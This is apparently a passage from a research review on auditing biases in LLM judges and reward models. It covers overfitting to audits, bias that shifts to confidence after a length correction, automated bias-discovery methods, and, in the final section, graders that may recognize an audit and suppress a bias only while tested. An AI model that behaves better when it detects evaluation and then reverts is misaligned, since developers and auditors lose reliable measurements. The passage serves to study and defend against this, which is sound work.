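| Claimed majority | Yes | +1.0 | +3.0 | +2.4 |
| Emotional tone | Yes | +1.2 | +2.0 | +3.4 |
| Order of answers | Yes | −5.4 | −3.8 | −23.3 |
| Invented citations | No | +2.4 | +6.4 | +10.8 |
| Confident wording | No | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Professional formatting | No | −2.6 | −1.2 | −2.6 |

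Yin and colleagues emphasize that the detector made judges worse in five of the nine held-out cases, but the drops are small. The largest is a net loss of 13 verdicts out of 500, which is significant by McNemar's test only if fewer than about 45 verdicts changed. The judges were already right on 91% to 99% of these pairs, so they had little room to improve. The detector also harmed judges most on answer order, which it was trained on, so a case being held out cannot be the only reason for a bad result.

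The gains on invented citations are larger and suggest that some of the training transferred. However, the wrong answer always had the citation, so a judge that had learned to penalize every citation would also have scored higher.

Other studies hold out something different. Crome, the training method of Srivastava and colleagues, did well on many kinds of harmless change that its training had not targeted. *Inside the Unfair Judge* held out three sets of questions. A simple statistical model used a judge's internal activity to predict which edited answers would lose marks on these new questions. Its AUC was 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for a model that used only the text (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The kinds of edit were the same as before, so this shows transfer to new questions but not to new features.

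A held-out feature works as a test only once. If a developer sees that a grader fails on formatting and adds formatting pairs to its training, the next audit needs another feature.

### Picking the luckiest grader

Nobody has to train on an audit to overfit to it. Suppose a developer writes 50 prompts for an LLM judge, and with every one of them the judge prefers the longer answer 60% of the time. The developer tests each prompt on 100 pairs. The standard error of each result is

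√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049

or about 4.9 percentage points. The lowest of 50 independent results is, on average, about 2.25 standard errors below the true value:

0.60 − 2.25 × 0.049 = 0.49

The best-looking prompt should therefore show a preference of about 49% and seem unbiased. On fresh pairs, it will go back to about 60%.

This can happen even when some prompts are less biased than others. Suppose their true preferences average 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, about the same as the sampling error. A prompt that measures 50% in the audit will then have a true preference of about 55% on average. Choosing it is a real improvement, but only about half as large as the audit suggests.

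If the developer tests all the prompts on the same 100 pairs, their errors will be correlated, so choosing the best prompt will select less for luck. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of the 50 equally biased prompts should show about 52%. Using more pairs also helps. With 1,000 independent pairs per prompt, the best prompt should show 56.5%.

The easiest remedy is to retest only the winning prompt, on new pairs. The selection in this example takes 5,000 verdicts. Another 400 would measure the winner's preference to within about 5 percentage points, enough to distinguish 60% from 50%. Arithmetic and older research into test data support this precaution, but no one has yet measured well how much luck contributes when developers choose real graders.

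### How long can an audit stay secret?

The problem gets worse if the developer uses each result to decide what to try next. For k graders fixed in advance and n pairs, the expected exaggeration is at most

√(ln k / 2n)

which is 14 points for 50 graders and 100 pairs. It grows slowly, and ten times as many graders would raise it by only about a quarter. When each new grader depends on earlier results, the error can grow roughly with √(k/n) instead, so ten times as many attempts could triple it.

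In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) assigned labels at random, so no classifier could truly predict them more than 50% of the time. They selected the variables that seemed useful in both the training data and the test data, and the resulting classifier appeared to be more than 60% accurate on the test data. Their remedy is a program that controls access to the test data. It answers the analyst's questions from the training data as long as both sets give roughly the same answer. Otherwise, it gives the test result with random noise added. After enough disagreements, the test data must be replaced.

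In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions. The organizer reports a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. This gives contestants much less information they could use to raise their scores through luck.

Both ideas suit audits. The developer works with one set of pairs, while an independent auditor keeps a sealed set and reports as little as possible about it. Both ideas still require a large sample. With 100 pairs, the margin needed to rule out luck is more than 10 points, so the auditor would also fail to report many real improvements.

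Sealed pairs protect against memorization and lucky selection. They offer little protection against a grader that has learned the rewriting model's habits if the same model wrote the sealed pairs from the same instructions. If the grader runs on a company's servers, the auditor also has to send the pairs to the company to get them graded, after which they are no longer fully secret.

### When another bias takes over

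A correction can work exactly as intended on audit pairs and still make a chatbot worse. Suppose a grader gives one undeserved point for length and another for confidence, and a developer removes the point for length. A chatbot has two possible answers to a question:

| Answer | True quality | Score before correction | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and hedged | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
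| Short and confident | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The grader picks the better answer before the correction but the worse, more confident one afterward. An audit of length would show complete success, because the effect of length has fallen from one point to zero. The effect of confidence is still one point, but it now decides the outcome.

For another chatbot, the same correction might help. If its second answer were short and hedged and had a quality of 5.2, the grader would wrongly choose the long answer before the correction and the better, short answer afterward. Whether the correction helps depends on what the chatbot can write, which no audit of the grader measures.

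Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove a general version of this. They construct four cases with the same grader, correction and audit results, and change only the language model that trains on the scores. The correction succeeds in one case, succeeds with a side effect in another, shifts the problem to another feature in a third, and overcorrects in the fourth. No score calculated from the audit's answers can distinguish these cases, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. The proof shows that such cases exist but doesn't show how common they are.

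They also produced a real example by training Llama 3.2 3B on the scores of a leading reward model, with and without a penalty for length. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, but it also raised the model's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and cut its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty was responsible.

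It is less certain that extra confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Confidence rose only slightly, and pressure to be brief could have hurt the answers in other ways. The penalty was also very strong, at 8 points per 100 tokens. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, the same reward model scored better answers about 9 points higher than worse ones on average. The experiment therefore shows what a heavy, arbitrary penalty can do, but a small one based on an audit might have much less effect.

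Lamparth and colleagues also retested published corrections by letting corrected reward models choose the best of several answers. One correction, the regression-based length adjustment LWR, cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all the answers to AlpacaEval's instructions. But among answers to the same instruction, which are the ones a grader chooses between, four of the five reward models now preferred shorter answers. On school mathematics problems, all five still preferred longer ones. The accuracy of the chosen answers fell by 3.6 points for one model.

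Developers therefore need to look at the answers a corrected grader selects. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing the grader with at least two language models of different origin and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. They surveyed 30 earlier works on correcting bias, and none reported enough to rule out a shift to another bias.

In the TriviaQA experiment, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who relied on that test would have noticed nothing. An LLM judge could also miss a problem if it shares the corrected grader's bias. Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 assess the answers that their corrected reward model produced, and it rated them as less padded and sycophantic, with similar quality, but they did not have it assess confidence.

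Human checks avoid the shared bias of two similar models, but people have biases too and may like a confident wrong answer, so it is best to have them check facts as well as state a preference. They can skip the questions on which the old and corrected graders choose the same answer. Detecting a 60% preference for one grader's choices takes about 200 of the remaining comparisons.

### Finding features nobody listed

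If a correction can shift the problem to a feature that nobody thought to audit, auditors need ways to find such features. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, automate the search with a strong language model, called the teacher, and seven known biases:

1. The teacher rewrites the worse answer in each pair to add a known bias.
2. The judge under study compares the answers, and the program collects its mistakes.
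3. The judge explains each mistake, then explains its faulty reasoning in more depth.
4. The teacher reads the explanations, proposes new biases and merges duplicates.
5. The teacher adds each proposed bias to the worse answers in a second dataset, JudgeBench. If the judge makes more mistakes than before, the bias joins the list and the search starts again.

The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small judges, including preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that repeat the source text exactly. On average, the biases it kept raised the judges' error rate on JudgeBench by 6.9 points.

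The fifth step accepts any increase, however small, so a proposal with no effect has about an even chance of passing. JudgeBench has 620 pairs, so if a rewrite changes 30% of the verdicts at random, the standard error is √(0.30/620), or 2.2 points. The useless proposals that pass would then show an average increase of about 1.8 points, because the program keeps only those that scored higher by chance. Lai and colleagues report effects on the same pairs they used for selection, so their figures include this exaggeration.

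Luck cannot explain most of the 6.9 points, but the rewriting itself might. The experiment had no neutral rewrite for comparison, and the teacher may have made the wrong answers more polished regardless of which bias it was adding. Length is another possible cause. On RewardBench, rewriting raised Llama 3.1 8B's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but the rate fell to 27.9% after the researchers cut the new answers to their original length. Most of the increase disappeared, though the researchers conclude that length is not the main cause, because errors stayed above the original rate. But cutting also damages an answer, which makes a wrong one easier to reject, so the test does not show whether length was the main cause.

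Lai and colleagues also trained two judges on data containing the new biases, which lowered the judges' error rates on RewardBench by about one point. But they had used RewardBench to find the biases, so this was not a fresh test either.

RewardExplainer, by He and colleagues, is stricter because it requires each proposed behavior to pass two tests, one that adds the behavior and one that removes it. From just 50 pairs, it found six suspected biases in one reward model, including repeating the user's details and stating uncertainty precisely, such as "with roughly 80–90% confidence".

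A behavior can still pass both tests by luck. If it had no effect and incidental wording moved each score up or down at random, it would pass both a quarter of the time. Features that an older method chose from a fixed list passed 19% to 23% of the time, no better than chance. Of RewardExplainer's proposals, 38% to 48% passed, but luck would account for between a third and a half of those passes if real effects always pass.

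Testing proposals on fresh data solves most of this problem. An auditor could select biases on one half of JudgeBench and measure them on the other. Useless proposals would then show an average effect of zero. For RewardExplainer, a useless proposal that passed once would have only a one-in-four chance of passing again on new pairs. A second rewriting model and a neutral rewrite for comparison would help rule out effects of the rewriting itself.

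The correction should also be compared with retraining on ordinary data. When He and colleagues retrained the same reward model on pairs containing the suspected biases, its accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of such weaknesses, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on an equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so targeting the biases accounted for only 2.5 of the 8.5 points gained. On JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark from *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, targeting accounted for 4.4 of the 5.5 points gained.

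### Could a grader recognize an audit?

Vohra and Ravikiran found that language models can often identify an obvious fairness test afterward, but did not determine whether recognizing the test changes their verdicts. When Yin and colleagues warned judges about invented citations before the comparison, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 90.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 51.0% to 74.8% for Gemma. A judge that worked out the purpose of a citation audit without a warning might improve just as much on the audit, then return to its usual behavior in ordinary grading.

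The effect depends on the feature. A warning about formatting slightly lowered the accuracy of all three judges. Telling a judge to look for bias in general may also help less than naming the bias. When Claude reviewed its own verdicts for a named bias, its accuracy on the citation pairs rose by 5.6 points, compared with 2.0 points when it looked for "any systematic bias".

Reward models that return only a score do not reason about a test, but their internal activity can still differ for edited answers. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, a classifier could use a judge's internal activity to tell edited inputs from unedited ones, even when the judge gave both the same score. The difference probably reflects the edit itself, such as a label naming GPT-2 as the author, and isn't evidence that the judge detected the audit.

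The best protection is to make audit pairs look like ordinary work. An auditor can take answers from the grader's normal workload, make small edits, and submit the two versions separately among other requests. The auditor can then repeat some pairs with an explicit warning about the target feature. If the warning greatly reduces the measured effect, the grader can suppress the bias when told what to look for, and an audit that reveals its purpose may understate the bias.
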